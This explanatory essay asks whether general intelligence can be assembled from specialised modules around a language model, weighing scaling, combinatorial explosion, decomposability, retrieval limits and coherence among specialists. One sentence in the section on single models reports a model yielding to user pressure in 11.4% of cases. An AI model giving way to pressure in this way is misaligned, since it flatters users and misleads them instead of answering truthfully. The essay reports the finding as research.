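# Can general intelligence be assembled from specialised parts around a language model? Scaling and combinatorial limits

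## The claim that general intelligence can be assembled from parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect a developer to train one model that is general by itself. Others favour the systems route, in which general intelligence comes from connecting specialised parts to a language model. The language model interprets the task and selects the next step, while search indexes, memory stores, programs and other models supply what it lacks. Commercial coding assistants and research tools are already built roughly this way.

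Each part added to a language model brings a new ability, but also new ways to combine it with existing parts, new ways to fail, and more messages for other parts to read. The standing objection to building general intelligence this way is that if these multiply faster than useful ability, adding parts stops helping long before the system is general. Whether that happens may well differ from part to part, and may depend on how good the central language model is.

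### One call to a model, and what the parts add

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each time a program runs the model on some text is a call, and the context window limits how much text the model can process in one call. The model's built-in knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and it retains nothing from a call after the call ends. In *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, Chen, Ye and Wang (2025) trace a standalone model's main weaknesses to these facts: it produces fluent falsehoods, it lacks recent information, and long tasks overflow its context window.

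A language model cannot run a search itself, but it can output text that requests one. The software around it, called the scaffold, reads the request, runs the search and adds the result to the text of the next call. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer. A language model that works in a loop like this, using tools and receiving their results, is called an agent. The model in an agent is the reasoning core, and anything it can call on is a module.

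Retrieval is the most common module. Chen and colleagues describe the usual method, in which software cuts documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The software also turns the query into a vector, picks the few closest chunks and adds them to the context. Memory can apply much the same method to the system's own past, such as notes and earlier results that the scaffold saves after one call and loads before another. Tools are ordinary programs, such as a calculator, a database or a code interpreter, that let the core compute exactly and act on the world.

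A planner turns a goal into an ordered list of steps. It is often the core itself, prompted to write a plan before acting. A verifier, which may be a test suite, a second model or a person, checks a result. An orchestrator divides a task among other agents and merges what they send back. These agents can work at the same time, and because each has its own context window, together they can read far more than one agent could. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a lone agent is a single point of failure, whereas a second agent can independently derive the result again.

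Chen and colleagues write the system as a function f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components, and D the design that fixes how they connect. Most of the argument about the systems route concerns D. Components are easy to obtain, but it may be hard to work out how a new one should interact with everything else.

### A financial report, step by step

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, use a financial analysis report as their example of a task that may exceed any single agent. Their version has four agents, A to D. With the mechanics filled in, it runs roughly like this:

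1. A user asks for an analysis of a company's year. The scaffold puts the request into A's context window, along with instructions and a description of each agent that A can call. A is the orchestrator.
2. A outputs a request for source material. The scaffold starts B, which has a search tool. B runs its own loop of searching and reading, saves the company's filings as files, and returns their locations with some market news.
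3. A sends the locations to C, a specialist in parsing documents. C extracts revenue and net income and returns a small table.
4. A sends the table and the news to D, which can execute code. D writes a short program, runs it, and returns growth rates and trends.
5. A's context now holds the request, the table, the news and the trends. A writes the report.

The example has no verifier. A careful developer would add one after step 3, perhaps a program that checks whether the quarterly revenues add up to the annual figure and sends C back to the filings if they don't.

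In this version A never reads the filings, because they might be several times longer than its context window. The risk is that C leaves out a footnote and A has no way to detect the omission.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the collective has a capability, financial analysis, that none of its members holds. This is true in their example, but the members are limited mostly by which tools they can access. B can search, for instance, and D can run code. A single agent with all of these tools could do the job in one loop, as long as the work fit in its context window. The example therefore shows what agents can do by pooling tools. Whether pooling also yields abilities that no member has in any form is a harder question, and the stronger versions of the systems route depend on the answer.

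### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong form of the claim is that coordinated parts are enough for general intelligence, even if none of them is general. The weak form is that a capable core is necessary and becomes general only once it has the parts.

The strong form of the claim is older than language models. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert built a robot at MIT that used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. In *Smart Machines*, Minsky (1996) recalls that one researcher tried to find the edges of objects, which failed when edges were hidden or faint, and another tried to find surfaces, which also worked only some of the time. No single method was dependable, so they had to combine methods. Minsky based a theory of the mind on this experience. In Chapter 1 of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he promises to show how to build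 a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself".

The prevailing view at the time favoured a single agent over many parts. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) quotes the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who wrote in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net". Singh also reports that few people tried to implement much of Minsky's theory, and Minsky conceded in 1996 that it was "almost impossible to get any two different AI programs to cooperate". For example, a chess program could not work with a program that recognised printed letters. Language models eased this difficulty because they can read a written description of a program and then write a request to it. Shared standards, including the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, now cover much of the technical detail of making such requests.

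The fullest statement of the strong form is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each AI service is a tile that covers some region. Given a new task, the system looks up the nearest tile. If no tile covers the task, a slower and more resource-intensive service builds one, and automated AI research can build entirely new kinds of service. Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) and holds that it would already be general intelligence. In a set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler writes that the C in CAIS "does the work of 'G' in AGI".

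Finding the nearest tile is fast. Drexler cites an algorithm that picks the 100 nearest neighbours out of more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. It is less clear that the nearest tile is the right one, or that a task like "find out why sales fell" is a point in the space before someone has broken it down. This is the most serious difficulty for the strong form, because if the part that divides and assigns the work must understand any task well enough to divide it, that part already looks general. Drexler answers that managing is itself a set of narrower services, since running a chemical plant takes only a limited share of what its chemists and accountants know.

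Tomašev and colleagues rely less on coordination and more on the capability of the parts. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis says that general capability first appears in a network of agents that are each below AGI, which they define as being unable to do some of the tasks that people routinely do. These agents can be very capable, and many may be copies of the same model. Part of their argument is that a frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper specialists and need routers to choose among them. They add that the change could be sudden if somebody introduced a much better orchestrator into a network that already had the skills. Their proposed sign that AGI has arrived is that the network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains. *Holos* (2026), which describes a very large multi-agent system, goes furthest and suggests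 that AGI may be a property of a whole ecosystem of agents.

*Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to prove that assembled specialists outperform a single learner. It assumes K kinds of task, each of which varies in only d dimensions, far fewer than the D dimensions of the raw input. The number of examples needed to have one near every point of a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a single learner's error after N examples shrinks only like N^(−1/D). A set of K specialists, one for each kind of task, has an error of about K × N^(−1/d). With ten kinds of task, D = 20, d = 5 and constants ignored, the single learner is slightly ahead at a million examples (an error of 0.50 against 0.63). At a billion, the specialists have less than half its error (0.16 against 0.35), and the ratio keeps growing as examples are added.

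The result assumes that the router sending each input to its specialist makes no mistakes, which excludes the routing errors that critics worry about. It also assumes that the single learner has to cover all D dimensions as though the tasks had no structure, when a large network might find that structure in training. Drexler's own report describes a 2017 translation model in which thousands of small "expert" networks came to specialise in different aspects of text without anyone assigning them roles. The mathematics supports a division of labour but does not establish whether it belongs inside or outside the model.

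Engineers use the term "compound AI systems" for a milder position. The term comes from a 2024 post by Matei Zaharia and colleagues at Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, who observed, as Chen and colleagues recount, that the better results increasingly came from systems of components rather than standalone models. This claim is about performance, and a person can accept it without holding any view on AGI.

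*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) makes the weak claim about AGI directly. Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, argues that a language model is a vast store of patterns that is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. In Chang's view, it also needs a layer that selects the relevant patterns, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, keeps a record of commitments, and decides when to assert something and when to refuse. One of Chang's experiments shows how much the selection matters. Chang gave models two worked examples in which the minus sign means plus (7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7), then asked for 8 − 3. Every leading model that Chang tested switched its answer from 5 to 11.

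This is good evidence that a little context can override a great deal of training. It is weaker evidence for a separate layer, since the model made the switch by itself, in one call, from two lines of text. Chang's theory also implies a limit to how much adding context can help. The benefit of further examples levels off while their drawbacks keep growing, so past some point more examples make the answer worse.

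### The case for one model

The rival view is that generality comes from training. Scott Reed and colleagues wrote in 2022, in a passage that Liao and colleagues quote, that a generally capable agent "can be obtained through scaling data, compute and model parameters". The best reason for believing this is that improving a single model improves many skills at once. A better model writes better search queries, plans and code, and spots more mistakes, without anyone having to design connections between these skills. An assembled system gets that benefit only by swapping in the better model, which raises the question of what the assembly contributed. Some critics say the assembly contributes less than the model does, and less with each new generation of models.

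The computation behind AI progress has also grown unusually steadily. In *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computation. They add that scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate computation to performance, have predicted progress well over limited ranges. Their subject is progress from AGI to superintelligence, and they treat scaling and collectives of agents as separate paths to it that may run in parallel.

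In 2019, Drexler thought it would be surprising if any one network architecture were optimal for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. He may still be right that no single architecture is optimal for all three. But a single model now translates, describes pictures and writes programs well enough that a developer doesn't need to assemble those services from separate networks. This counts against the version of the strong claim in which every part is narrow.

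Liao and colleagues reply that no model leads on every benchmark, and that one set of parameters serving many tasks must be a compromise among the settings that would suit each task best. They derive a formula for the resulting penalty, which grows with the distance between the shared setting and a task's own best setting, and with how sharply performance on that task falls away from its best setting. The derivation assumes that each task has an isolated best setting. But in a network with more parameters than it needs, many settings usually fit a task equally well, and some may suit several tasks at once. The penalty is plausible for small models, but whether it occurs in large ones is an empirical question.

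Tomašev and colleagues argued more simply in 2025 that existing agents were patchy and could not finish long tasks. They cited time horizons of under three hours in software work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The evaluation group METR has since measured horizons of more than three hours in newer models. Those models work in a loop with tools, however, so both camps can cite the gain as support.

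The weak claim depends largely on whether coordination happens inside the language model or in a separate layer. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, which includes planning and checking. Chang argues that this training produces only a more fluent imitation of deliberation, and cites GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, which gave way to users' pressure in 11.4% of cases, a rate that had risen along with capability. A defender of the single model would say that training will improve planning and checking as it does other skills. If so, the layer Chang considers missing would be part of the model, and the weak claim would be reduced to the sensible observation that a model needs access to files, programs and current information.

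### What would count as general

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that a system assembled from parts might not be intelligent even if it performed well on everything. They think intelligence is marked by doing "more with less", which means applying a few compressed ideas across fields by analogy, as physicists do when they use one inverse-square law to describe gravity, electrostatics and sound. They use the phrase "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" for systems that need another component for each ability they gain.

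In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that people would fail this test. In one experiment that Kilov reviews, participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to send weak rays from many directions so that they meet at the tumour. Participants had already read about a general who splits an army into small groups that converge on a fortress, but only 3 of 15 found the solution without a prompt to use the story. Expertise transfers just as poorly. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and chess masters lose most of their advantage in recalling positions when the pieces are placed at random. Expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one.

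Kilov argues that if this is what human intelligence consists of, then an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised modules with only weak links between them, should also count as general intelligence.

The evidence for narrowness is good, but it only partly supports the conclusion. When the experimenters told participants to use the story, everyone solved the problem in one experiment and 76% reached at least a partial solution in another. The participants could apply the idea but lacked a signal that it was relevant. An archipelago of specialisms constantly needs that signal from some component that selects which specialism to use. People also acquire new specialisms throughout their lives, so the comparison should include whatever builds them. Drexler's model includes such a builder, while Kilov's sketch barely describes one. Kilov also grants that real transfer across fields sometimes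 happens, citing the inverse-square law.

Another way to settle the question is to measure general intelligence, but the result depends a good deal on how the scores are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) starts from a test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that scores a model in ten cognitive domains and takes the ordinary mean, so a very high score in mathematics can offset a zero in memory. Fourati instead uses the generalised mean, which raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. This gives the ordinary mean at p = 1, the geometric mean in the limit as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean at p = −1. Weak scores have more influence as p falls, and as p approaches minus infinity only the lowest score counts. Fourati's final measure averages the results for all p between −1 and 1.

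A hypothetical system with four faculties illustrates the effect. Its core is strong at all of them except memory. One developer spends a year improving the strong faculties with better specialist modules, while another connects a mediocre memory store.

| System | Reasoning | Knowledge | Mathematics | Memory | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core alone | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 52 | 30 |
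| With better specialists | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 77.5 | 56 | 31 |
| With a memory store | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 78 | 75 |

The two developers did about equally well on the ordinary mean, but the first barely raised the harmonic mean, while the second more than doubled it. A strict measure is therefore not biased against assembled systems as such. Adding a module that fills a gap raises the score much more than adding another specialist in a field that is already strong.

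The measure lowers GPT-4's (2023) score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's (2025) from 58% to 24%. Much of GPT-5's drop comes from its score of zero for storing long-term memories. Part of the drop is an artefact of how zeros are handled. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on the number chosen. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% with Fourati's number, but would be about 39% with a floor of 1%.

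An average of this kind cannot measure whether the faculties work together. A memory store that scores 50 on a memory test adds the same amount to the average whether or not the core consults it halfway through a proof.

### Where a limit could arise

In the financial report example, the system could fail at several points as the number of documents, tools or steps grows. B must decide which filings and news stories to fetch, and the supply of documents that look relevant grows faster than the space in A's context window. A must choose which agent or tool to call, which is trivial with three options but much harder with ten thousand. The steps must also come in a workable order, and the number of possible orders rises steeply with the number of steps, which is the core of the formal argument about combinatorial explosion.

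Errors also pass from one agent to another. If C reads a table in thousands as though it were in millions, the report overstates the company's revenue a thousandfold, yet the growth rates that D computes are still correct and the quarterly figures still add up to the annual total. With forty agents instead of four, somebody has to read all their results, notice where two of them disagree, and decide which one to believe.

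## Why combinations grow so fast, and when that matters

A system of four agents contains six pairs that might need to exchange information, and a system of forty contains 780. In general, n parts have n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise links, because each part can link to n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every link twice. Larger combinations can also cause problems. Three tools may work in every pair and still fail when the core uses all three on one task. In principle, a developer therefore has to consider every subset of the parts, and there are 2^n subsets because each part is either in or out.

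| Parts | Links to a central hub | Possible pairwise links | Possible subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Better language models won't change these figures. How much the figures matter depends on which combinations someone has to build or check. Most assembled systems use a hub, in which tools connect to the reasoning core and not to one another, so a developer with 100 tools writes only 100 connections. The parts can still affect one another, however. In the financial report example, C's mistakes can reach D through A, even though C and D never exchange a message.

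A huge number of cases doesn't always require a huge amount of checking. A calculator that adds two numbers of up to ten digits accepts 10^20 different pairs of inputs. Nobody needs to test them all, because one short procedure is correct for every pair.

### Lighthill and the theorem provers

James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, brought the objection into AI policy when Britain's Science Research Council asked him for an outsider's view of the field. After two months of reading and talking to researchers, he concluded in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) that AI had disappointed almost everywhere. He singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion, by which he meant that the number of ways to group the items in a store of knowledge grows explosively as the store gets larger.

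Theorem-proving programs were a clear case. They start from axioms and apply logical rules until they reach the statement they have to prove. If ten rule applications are possible at every step, there are 10 possible chains of steps after one step, 100 after two and a billion after nine. A computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time. This is why Lighthill wrote that the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

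The programs that did work used heuristics, which for Lighthill meant stored knowledge from people's experience with the same type of problem. DENDRAL, for example, used a great deal of detailed chemistry to infer the structure of molecules from mass spectra. Lighthill considered this a setback for the more ambitious versions of AI, because people were supplying the intelligence.

John McCarthy, a founder of the field, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic is by definition a device for reducing it. His example was chess, where early programmers assumed that the formula for judging positions mattered most, but experiments showed that the choice of which moves to examine mattered more. McCarthy admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics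 for theorem proving.

Lighthill was right about unguided search, which is no more feasible now than it was then, but his forecasts were much worse. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach" and that programs could learn to recognise only very small spoken vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Neural networks now recognise both handwriting and large spoken vocabularies, because they get their guidance from examples and don't need experts to write it down. Most of those examples are still things that people wrote, said or drew, so his point about borrowed human intelligence has held up better than his forecasts.

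### Two modern versions

In *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022) apply the counting argument to AGI. They define a system's complexity as the number of its sensors and the number of environmental conditions in which it has to work. Their example is a washing machine with one sensor for weight (light or heavy) and one for dirt (mild or dirty). The machine may therefore face four situations, or contingencies. It can succeed or fail in each, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible patterns of performance, and in only one of them does it succeed in all four situations.

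With A sensors that each have s possible readings, and E environmental factors that each take t values, there are s^A × t^E contingencies. Twenty sensors with two possible readings each produce 1,048,576 contingencies, even without environmental factors. If each contingency can end in success or failure, there are 2^1,048,576 possible patterns of success and failure, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

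The derivation assumes that every part works perfectly, that the designer has no prior knowledge, and that the right response to one reading may depend on all the others. The last assumption causes the exponential growth. Haug and colleagues show that if each sensor's contribution is independent, a designer can assess the sensors one at a time, and the 20 sensors need only 40 assessments, although environmental factors still multiply. They also say that expertise and well-chosen tests reduce the problem, and they cite the US Navy's Aegis combat system, an enormously complex, loosely connected collection of subsystems with a history of reliable operation.

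One of their own examples shows that the number of possible cases can be a poor guide to difficulty. They put the number of possible colour images of 100 by 100 pixels at more than 10^28,000, but neural networks classify photographs well after training on a minute fraction of them. As they acknowledge, most of the possible images are random noise that a system would hardly ever encounter. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on testing every case to certify a complex system, and some reason to expect surprises in rare situations. It is much weaker as an argument that nobody can build a generally capable system, since a system can respond correctly to cases that no one has listed.

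Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024), in *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, worry instead that an AI system might become erratic once its complexity passes a critical level. In their simulation, each system consists of 2 to 20 benchmark scores, and the average score stands for the system's complexity. The scores tend to rise while the average is below 0.8, but above that level the program replaces the upward drift with random fluctuations.

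Susnjak and colleagues call the 0.8 threshold an "arbitrary marker". Because they wrote the instability into the rules, the simulation is no evidence that real systems have such a threshold. It does test whether an observer who sees only the scores could detect one, and with 20 benchmarks their method found about 95% of the transitions within ten time steps. Using the average score as a measure of complexity ignores how a system is built, so a single model and an assembly of a hundred parts count as equally complex if they score the same. They thought that language models would probably level off before reaching a critical point. The journal version, *Over the Edge of Chaos?* (2026), adds a comparison with the "jagged" abilities of real models, which are strong at some tasks and weak at others. However, the simulation is about scores that become erratic over time, not scores that differ between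 tasks.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the broader claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, because intelligence comes from complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. If they are right, neither a single large model nor an assembly of specialised parts can achieve AGI, so their argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

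### Simon's watchmakers

The best-known answer to the counting argument predates the Lighthill report and comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon asked how complex things can arise when their parts could be arranged in so many ways. To illustrate, he told a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, so each time a watchmaker adds a part, there is a 1% chance that he is interrupted. When he puts down an unfinished assembly, it falls to pieces.

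Tempus builds each watch as one assembly, so he needs to add 1,000 parts in a row without a call. The chance of that is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. He loses about 100 parts of progress on average in each failed attempt, so he adds a part roughly 2.3 million times for every watch he finishes.

Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. That takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies. He has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of finishing each one without interruption, and if he is interrupted, he has only a few pieces to put back together. Including this repeated work, he has to add a part or unit about 1,170 times per watch.

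Tempus therefore works about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon estimated 4,000 times, because he counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts when a completed one takes ten, but this hardly affects the lesson. If the watches had 2,000 parts, Hora's work would roughly double, while Tempus's would increase about 23,000 times.

In an AI system, the equivalent of Hora's stable unit is an intermediate result that a verifier has checked and the scaffold has saved. If a later step fails, the system loses only the work done since the last save. Hora's method works only if finished units fit together, which is a large assumption for anything less standardised than a watch.

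Simon's second example is closer to search. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so there are 100^10 = 10^20 combinations, and a burglar who tries them blindly will need to try half of them on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, there are just as many combinations, but the burglar can solve one dial at a time, with about 50 trials for each and 500 in all.

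Hora and the burglar can work piece by piece because of a property that Simon calls near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside them. Each subsystem therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behaviour in the long run.

Simon explains this with a well-insulated building. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out in hours, while differences between rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough, because only a room's average temperature affects its neighbours.

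The financial report example relies on the same property, since A can work from C's small table only if the rest of the report needs just a few totals from the filings. If a footnote changes what those totals mean, the task is less decomposable than A's division requires.

Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all imaginable systems, but he thought they were common in nature because systems with stable intermediate forms are the ones that have had time to evolve. He also found the pattern in organisations, where most people deal with only a few colleagues. This is good reason to expect that much human work divides well, since people have already arranged it for departments and individuals to do separately. There is less reason to expect this of problems that people have not managed to divide, and an AGI would have to handle some of those too.

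### Modules that reduce one another's search

Simon's answer depends on parts that interact weakly, whereas Ben Goertzel, a developer of the OpenCog AGI project, hopes to solve the problem with parts that interact strongly. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2017) proposes that a general intelligence needs separate learning mechanisms for different kinds of memory, such as facts, skills and goals, and that each mechanism on its own will run into a combinatorial explosion. In cognitive synergy, the mechanisms help one another when they get stuck.

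An experiment from the same project shows how this could work. In *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*, Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) combined a logical reasoner with a mechanism that gives every stored fact an importance score. The reasoner prioritised facts with higher scores. When it derived a surprising conclusion, that conclusion's score went up, and some of the increase spread to related facts.

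The test problem was to infer who smokes from facts about smoking and friendship. The importance scores had helped little in earlier work on the plain version of this problem. When the researchers added many irrelevant people and relationships, the reasoner no longer reached the right conclusions in a reasonable time without the scores. With them, it needed about as many cycles when there was a lot of irrelevant material as when there was less.

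So one module can prune another's search, at least in what Goertzel and colleagues describe as a toy problem. But cognitive synergy is still more of a hope than an argument as a general answer to the combinatorial explosion. Its definition requires the modules to be connected so that they help one another, which gives no reason to expect that any particular set of modules will. Goertzel's formal version states the requirement as an inequality, roughly that going through another module must take fewer resources than continuing alone. A developer can check whether a given design meets that condition, but it may well not, and Goertzel presents the formalisation only as "a hopeful step" towards theorems. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes a successor to the earlier OpenCog designs, still discusses superhuman versions only on the assumption that the project succeeds.

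For one module to help another, the problem also has to be translated into a form the helper can use. Direct translation among five modules requires 20 one-way translations, one for each ordered pair. A common format reduces that to ten, because each module needs only one translation into the format and one out of it. Ordinary language now serves as such a format in systems built around a language model. This makes it easier for one module to use another's help, but doesn't necessarily make that help more useful.

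### Correct parts that don't make a correct whole

Even when a system has found suitable parts and each answers its own question well, the answers may contradict one another. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies this problem with probabilities, for which consistency has an exact definition. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single distribution over all possible outcomes could produce it. Suppose one agent gives the Republican candidate a 0.6 chance of winning an election, and another gives the Democrat 0.6. Either answer is acceptable by itself, but together they add up to 1.2, and the sum cannot exceed 1 because only one candidate can win.

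In Kotawala's setup, the system assigns each question to one specialist and copies that specialist's answer into a joint forecast. The forecast is a list of m numbers, and its residual is the straight-line distance from that list to the nearest coherent one. If one of the two candidates is certain to win and the forecast gives each a probability of 0.6, the nearest coherent list is (0.5, 0.5) and the residual is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14.

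The residual limits how much an opponent could gain from the inconsistency. Kotawala proves that, with stakes of one unit, the guaranteed profit from betting against the forecast is at most √m times the residual. Here the limit is √2 × 0.14 = 0.20. An opponent can make this amount by selling the system both bets at 0.60 each, collecting 1.20, and paying out 1.00 whoever wins.

According to a theorem in the same paper, coherent specialists guarantee a coherent joint forecast if and only if their own constraints already imply all the constraints on that forecast. A single extra link between two specialists' questions is enough to break the guarantee. In one trial, four specialists each estimated the chance that the largest stock-market flotation by a US AI start-up in 2026 would come from a particular sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but no specialist knew that the others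 existed, and their probabilities added up to 2.50.

Kotawala measured how common this is by randomly distributing questions among four small and mid-sized language models 1,876 times. The share of inconsistent forecasts ranged from 33% for questions linked by "and" to 94% for sets of outcomes where exactly one had to occur. Many inconsistencies were tiny, and the half of forecasts with the smallest residuals lost no measurable accuracy. A panel of stronger models was still inconsistent in 98% of the cases where exactly one outcome had to occur, although the average residual fell by 39%. Some inconsistency remained even when every specialist was a copy of the same model, so differences between models are only part of the cause.

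Repairing the forecast is easy once somebody has written down the constraint. For the four sectors, a program can subtract a quarter of the excess from each probability in about a millisecond. This makes the forecast consistent, but it lowers good and bad estimates by the same amount. Telling the specialists about the constraint and one another's answers reduced the average residual from 0.52 to 0.30 on the 20 hardest sets. A planner built on a frontier reasoning model, which could consult the specialists before submitting a forecast, removed the inconsistency in all 200 trials but used about 6.7 calls per question instead of one.

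Most of these trials simulated the routing of questions, and Kotawala supplied the constraints explicitly. In a real project, noticing that two questions are linked is often the harder job. Still, the work the planner's solution requires grows in proportion to the number of questions, far more slowly than 2^n. The contradictions came from a few specific links that nobody had told the specialists about, and one check of the total would have exposed them however many specialists there were.

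### When a large space is a real obstacle

A task might have 20 steps, with ten options at each step and only one sequence that works. There are 10^20 possible sequences, and with no other information, a system would have to try half of them on average. If experience narrows each step to two plausible options, about a million sequences remain, which a computer can manage if each trial takes little computing time. If a reliable check follows every step, the system needs at most 200 trials, even without experience.

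Guidance helps only if it doesn't rule out the right option. Steps can be checked one at a time only if the task is structured so that each step can be right or wrong by itself. The clicks help the burglar because turning one dial doesn't change the correct setting of another. If it did, a click would reveal little until all ten dials were right.

A large space of combinations is therefore a serious obstacle when the parts of the problem depend strongly on one another, earlier problems give no clue about where to look, and only the finished result can be tested. Cipher designers try to create these conditions, so that a key with one wrong digit is no more useful than a random one. Most ordinary work is easier because people can check it in stages. Programmers can run part of a program, and accountants can reconcile one account before they start on the next.

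Some valuable work comes close to the bad case. A company that chooses a product, a price and a market together may have few useful precedents, and it may learn only years later whether the combination was right. More modules give the company more options without making any of them easier to judge. Better guidance would help, and in an assembled system most of it has to come from the reasoning core.

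## Memory and retrieval: bringing the right information to the core

A company's filings or the results of a month's work may not fit into the reasoning core's context window, so retrieval and memory determine which text the core receives.

### From a document to the context window

Suppose a company's filings run to two million characters. A common approach, which *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) uses as a baseline, is to split them into 2,000 chunks of 1,000 characters each. A neural network called an embedding model then produces a vector for each chunk, a list of typically a thousand or more numbers, or dimensions.

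The software finds the chunks closest to a query by scoring each one on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the chunk's vector and the query's. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The ten best chunks take up roughly 2,500 tokens of the core's context, compared with about half a million for the complete filings.

Splitting a document can separate a table from the footnote that explains it. In the same paper, accuracy rose when agents also had an outline of the document's sections, by 2–25% with keyword search and by 6–35% with embeddings.

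An agent with its own memory has to write that memory as well as retrieve from it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested three designs. The simplest is a notepad that the model revises at every turn and rereads at the next. Mem0 extracts short memories at each step and later loads the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each problem. All three must select what to keep before the next task is known.

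### Which sets of documents a search can return

There are about 3 × 10^53 ways to choose ten documents from a million, and a question could in principle require any of these sets. But a search can return a particular set only if some query vector is closer to every document in the set than to any document outside it.

With two dimensions and vectors of equal length, the documents are points on a circle. Suppose there are four, arranged around the circle in the order A, B, C, D. The two documents closest to any query are always neighbours, so a search for the top two can return AB, BC, CD or DA, but never AC or BD. If A and C are the only documents that mention a lawsuit, no top-two search can return both. In three dimensions, the documents can be placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where a query that points midway between any two of them returns that pair.

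In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) require each relevant document to outscore every irrelevant one by at least 2γ, because very small differences are lost to noise and rounding. They proved that, for any number of dimensions d, a search can then return every set of k documents out of n only if there are at most (1 + 1/γ)^d such sets.

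The proof is short. Every set needs its own query vector. For any two different sets, there is a pair of documents that their queries must rank in opposite orders, each time by a clear gap, and this is possible only if the queries are at least 2γ apart. Only so many vectors of length 1 fit into the space with that spacing. For γ = 0.1, the formula gives these minimum numbers of dimensions:

| Documents | Any set of 2 | Any set of 10 | Any set of 100 | Any set of 1,000 |
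|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Most web-scale search uses embeddings with fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. Embeddings of these sizes therefore cannot retrieve every possible set of 1,000 documents from a large collection. The limit is much less restrictive for small sets. Going from a million documents to a billion multiplies the number of possible sets of ten by 10^30, but the minimum number of dimensions needed rises by only 29, because the number of queries that fit into the space grows exponentially with its dimensions.

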